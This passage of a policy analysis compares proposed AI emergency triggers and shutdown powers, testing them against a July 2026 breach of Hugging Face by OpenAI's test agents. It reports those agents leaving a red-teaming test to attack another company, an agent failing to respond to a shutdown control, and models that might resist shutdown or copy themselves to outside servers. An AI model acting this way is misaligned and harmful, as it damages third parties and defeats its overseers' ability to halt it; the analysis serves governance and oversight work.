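The remaining criteria include how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it is reversible. One criterion lets officials count small incidents together if they have the same cause. For example, no single non-consensual sexualised image created with the chatbot Grok would have counted as an international emergency, but users created about 6,700 of them an hour at the peak of one episode.

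Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, and nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in it. This shows how an ambiguous signal can fail the first criterion, which is whether AI was a cause. The sample is small, and other assessors might have judged the incidents differently.

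The test also exposed weaknesses in current law. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also generally requires harm to have occurred. A developer may know that someone has stolen its weights but never learn what the thief did with them.

Single-event triggers also miss ongoing harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on the presence of such harm would always be met, so officials would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes instead, as banks do with fraud losses. For instance, a regulator might investigate if the share rose from 0.07% to 0.10%. This would require developers to use the same definitions and publish figures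 regularly, which they don't yet do.

### Numbers and words such as "imminent"

| Proposal | Condition | Measurable or a matter of judgement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's shutdown order | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing control | Judgement | State officials, with court review afterwards |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Judgement | The Commerce Secretary |
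| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident at a company above the cost and revenue limits | Measurable coverage, but judgement about whether to order a shutdown | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | A number for the harm, but judgement about its likelihood | A federal judge |
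| Gomez and colleagues' red lines | One of three listed events | Mostly observable, though "loss of control" needs a definition | Open to governments to settle |
| Amodei's waiting period | A powerful new model is ready to help build its successor | Measurable wait, but "powerful" needs a definition | Whoever enforces the law |

Anthropic's numbers make its draft look more precise than it is. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model will soon enable a cyberattack causing $30 billion in damage. The damage is far above the limit, but the draft doesn't make clear whether a 5% chance makes the risk "imminent". If a halt cost $500 million and would prevent the attack, the cost-loss rule would favour it at any probability above 1.7%, but a judge who reads "imminent" as "likely" would refuse the halt.

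WHO's phrase "high risk" has the same weakness. Legislators could fix it by stating a minimum probability, or by telling officials to weigh the probability of harm against the losses a halt would cause. People could still disagree about the probability, but officials would know which question they have to answer.

### When each proposal would have responded to the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of the proposed triggers because the harm was real but well below $1 billion, and the attackers were a developer's own agents. OpenAI gave its account in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

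| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Suppose each proposal had already been in force, with the people and systems it needs:

| Proposal | When it would probably have applied | On whose report | Likely effect |
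|---|---|---|---|
| California's report | 20 July, with a report due by 22 July | OpenAI | A state investigation, but probably no shutdown order |
| SAFE AI Act | 20 July, or earlier if an evaluator inside OpenAI had noticed | OpenAI or the evaluator | A halt, if the Commerce Secretary thought the danger was still immediate |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably never | – | None |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably never | – | None, unless a judge thought a much larger attack was imminent |
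| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | 20 July | OpenAI | International coordination |
| Super Intelligence Force's planned reporting system | 20 July | OpenAI | A warning to the federal government |

California would probably not have used its order, because OpenAI began containing the agents the day it identified them. That restraint would have been justified if the containment worked, but state officials would have needed access to OpenAI's systems to check.

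The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident that preceded it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that an incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" to count, and this breach began inside such a test. It also involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the incident left the test when the agents reached another company's computers. Congress can remove the doubt now by adding one sentence to the bill.

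Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by then had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft bill is about future risk, so an evaluator could still have argued that agents able to breach one company might soon do much worse. But it would have been difficult to persuade a judge of this within days.

Faster reporting would have made little difference in this case. OpenAI disclosed its role one day after discovering it, within even the proposed 48-hour limit. The longer delay was the nine days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's recognition of it. A reporting deadline that ran from the start of the attack would have expired on 15 July, before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

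The victim's disclosure was the best opportunity to save time. On 16 July a public body could have asked every large developer to check whether its agents were responsible. If OpenAI had identified its agents as the source that day, containment would have started four days sooner. Most of these proposals depend on reports from the developer, so legislators could improve them by adding a way for victims to start such a check.

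None of this would have prevented the attack, which was over by 13 July. To stop it, someone inside OpenAI or an automatic control would have had to halt the test when the agents first left it.

### Developers hold the evidence

OpenAI was the only organisation that could easily have linked the attack to its own test. Gomez and colleagues think this is typical and that developers have the least incentive to report what they see. In September, ten members of Congress made a similar complaint about "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

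Outside auditors are the usual remedy, but they may hesitate to upset the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. California's advisers therefore suggested that the state could assign auditors to companies, CalMatters reports. The advisers also want to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside the companies.

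An on-site evaluator can still miss an attack if nobody is monitoring the agents. Liability might help, because it gives developers a financial reason to look for problems that regulators don't know about. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under existing law.

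### The emergency-powers objection

Vague triggers make it easier for governments to act on weak evidence, but also to abuse their powers. The Cato Institute warned in October 2026 that fear of AI could make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency occurs. Many US states define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any "man-made" threat, and then let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

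Cato wants governors to base emergency declarations on objective, verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Under its proposal, a declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would require new evidence and another vote, and the law would specify which powers apply to AI incidents. During COVID-19, after governors had used their emergency powers, Michigan's highest court struck down a law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless legislators extended them.

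The federal government's unpublished order against Anthropic in June makes this concern credible. CNA reports that the company had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But the episode also supports a new law with a narrow trigger, because officials who lack a suitable power may stretch one that was meant for other purposes.

Critics could reply to Cato that objective findings take time. Cato answers that its limits would still let a governor act in the first hours. That is true of the 14-day vote, but less clearly true of the requirement for independent findings. On 20 July, an independent body would first have had to obtain OpenAI's records.

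Legislators could handle this with a two-stage trigger, like the one for flood aid in Bangladesh. An official could order a three-day halt on limited evidence, but would need an independent finding to extend it and a legislative vote to keep it beyond two weeks. A short halt can have a lower threshold because it costs less. In the running example, a response costing 1 unit is worthwhile above a 5% chance of a crisis, and one costing 0.1 units is worthwhile above 0.5% if it prevents the same loss. A three-day halt meets that condition only if it gives people enough time to contain the danger.

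### Outdated tests and unrehearsed shutdowns

Technical thresholds can quickly become obsolete. Suppose the cost of training a model with a given ability halves every year. A system that costs $400 million to train today would cost $100 million in two years and would no longer exceed the limit in the AI Kill Switch Act, although it would be just as dangerous. Capability tests also lose their value once every new model passes them.

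Letting a regulator update the thresholds solves part of this problem, and Jacobs presents the SAFE AI Act as a law that can adapt to new technology. But developers will lobby over every update, so the regulator should have to publish its reasons for each one. Triggers based on events, such as the theft of a model's weights, will probably last longer because they don't depend on a particular test.

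A shutdown power may also fail when someone tries to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that an OpenAI agent once failed to respond to a shutdown control and staff had to stop it manually. A government that first discovers such a fault during an emergency will lose time it needs to respond.

Under California's proposal, developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their large systems, and would plan with cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. According to Al Bayan, independent technical bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Officials also need practice, because they would have to assess the evidence, issue a valid order and reach the right engineers, possibly outside working hours.

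Rehearsals can't solve the problem of models already running on independent outside servers, which California's report accepts are hard to disable. A developer can stop its own service, but it may have no way to recall a copy that someone else controls. For models that could escape this way, a trigger has to apply before the copy exists, when the evidence of danger is likely to be weaker.
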